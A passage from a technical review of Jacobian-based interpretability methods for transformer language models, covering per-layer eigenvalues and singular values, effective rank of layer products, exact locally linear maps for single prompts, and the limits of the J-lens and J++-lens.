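The J-lens compresses all the remaining layers into one matrix, but we can also examine the layers one at a time. A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the derivative of that output.

An *eigenvector* of the Jacobian is a direction that the layer only scales, by a factor called its eigenvalue. A pair of complex eigenvalues corresponds to a plane in which the layer both rotates and scales directions. But a layer can change a feature's direction without this showing in the eigenvalues. In the previous section, an MLP read a feature along (1, 0) and added 0.75 times its value along (0, 1). Leaving out the third coordinate, the Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0.75, 1). Both eigenvalues are 1, as they would be if the layer did nothing, yet the layer turns the feature's direction by 37 degrees.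 Ten such layers in a row would turn (1, 0) into (1, 7.5). The change does show in the *singular values*, which measure how much a matrix stretches or shrinks certain perpendicular directions. For one layer, they are 1.44 and 0.69.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed both kinds of values for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex, which they take as evidence that the models process information by rotation. But a matrix of independent random numbers would have a similar share of complex eigenvalues. An m × m matrix of this kind has about √(2m/π) real eigenvalues on average, or 51 for m = 4,096, so nearly 99% would be complex.

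Their comparison of input and output directions is more informative. For each layer, they found the 64 input directions it stretches most and the 64 output directions these map to. An overlap score of 1 means the two sets span the same space, and unrelated sets score about 0.016. In Llama, the score rose from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.70 near the end. Early layers therefore tend to move the features they amplify to new directions, while late layers amplify them more or less in place.

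The late layers score highly mostly because of the residual connection. Subtracting the identity matrix left the score below about 0.20 in every layer. Results from OLMo support this explanation, since its middle layers scored 0.95 before training and 0.65 after. Training thus makes these layers turn directions more, which fits the drift in feature directions found using crosscoders.

Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows how a small change at the first layer affects the last. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise the product with its *effective rank*, which equals r if r directions share all the squared stretching equally. Llama's effective rank was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096. In OLMo, training reduced it from about 326 to 42. When they removed the part of each Jacobian that is not reflected in its eigenvalues, like the 0.75 in the example, Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1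 to 45.4. The stretching is therefore concentrated in a few directions largely because layers feed some directions into others.

A low effective rank shows that the network amplifies small changes very unequally. It doesn't support their conclusion that only about seven directions survive the whole network and that this limits how many features can pass through it. If a network amplified one direction a thousandfold and left the other 4,095 unchanged, the effective rank would be 1.06, but no feature would be lost. The calculation also gave each layer a single token with no context, so it leaves out the part of the Jacobian that carries information between positions.

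### Exact linear maps for a single input

An ordinary Jacobian predicts how the output responds to a small change in the input, but multiplying it by the input doesn't generally return the output. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) constructs a different matrix that does. For example, many models use the function x·s(x) in their MLPs, where s is a smooth step from 0 to 1. At x = 2, s is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true slope is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76. If we hold s at 0.88 and treat only the first x as variable, the slope is 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives exactly the output.

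Golden does the same throughout the network, holding the attention weights, rescaling factors and gates at their values for one prompt. The result is one matrix per input token, and the model's final activation is

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the starting vector of token i. In several families of language models, the relative error was about one part in a million.

This accuracy follows from the construction, so it doesn't show that language models are nearly linear. Golden notes that the matrices can be completely different for a nearby input. They also don't reliably predict the effect of small input changes. In the example, moving x from 2 to 2.1 raises the true output by 0.11, but the frozen slope gives an increase of 0.09.

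The matrices are still useful for describing the computation on a single prompt. A few singular values were much larger than the rest, so a few directions account for most of each matrix's effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the output directions for these values decoded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden" in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but made no sense in the early layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the maps from the input to each layer also became lower-dimensional with depth. These measurements describe how the network builds its actual output, unlike an effective rank computed from ordinary derivatives, but they apply only to the prompt analyzed.

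### Small changes, averages and single words

Derivatives can fail to show that a neuron combines features. The "French and dog" neuron, for example, has zero derivative with respect to both f₁ and f₂ when they are small. Changing one feature at a time can also fail to show this, because the neuron may respond only when both features increase together.

Averaging can also hide strong effects. If a feature raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the J-lens doesn't show it. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the *J++-lens*. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster and combines these averages using positive or negative weights. In the example, weights of 1 and −1 would make the effect visible if the two halves fell into different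 clusters. But the final lens is still a single matrix, so it would have the wrong sign in one half of the contexts. Choosing the weights also requires labelled tasks, which the original lens doesn't need.

Unlike the other Jacobian methods, the J-lens is also limited to naming concepts that have their own token. Barez and colleagues count this among its main weaknesses. A continuous quantity has to appear as several words, much as a sparse dictionary covers a curve with overlapping latents. When Sonnet 4.5 was counting the characters in a 40-character line, the readout included "forty", "39", "41" and "fifty".

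The features the J-lens can find therefore depend partly on the model's vocabulary. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the reviewer and colleagues found that the lens produced Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences, such as crossword clues and lines of verse without context. Steering against these tokens made the model worse at identifying the kind of text it was reading. An English vocabulary needs several tokens for the same phrase, so the J-lens could miss this feature in another model even if the model represented it just as clearly.
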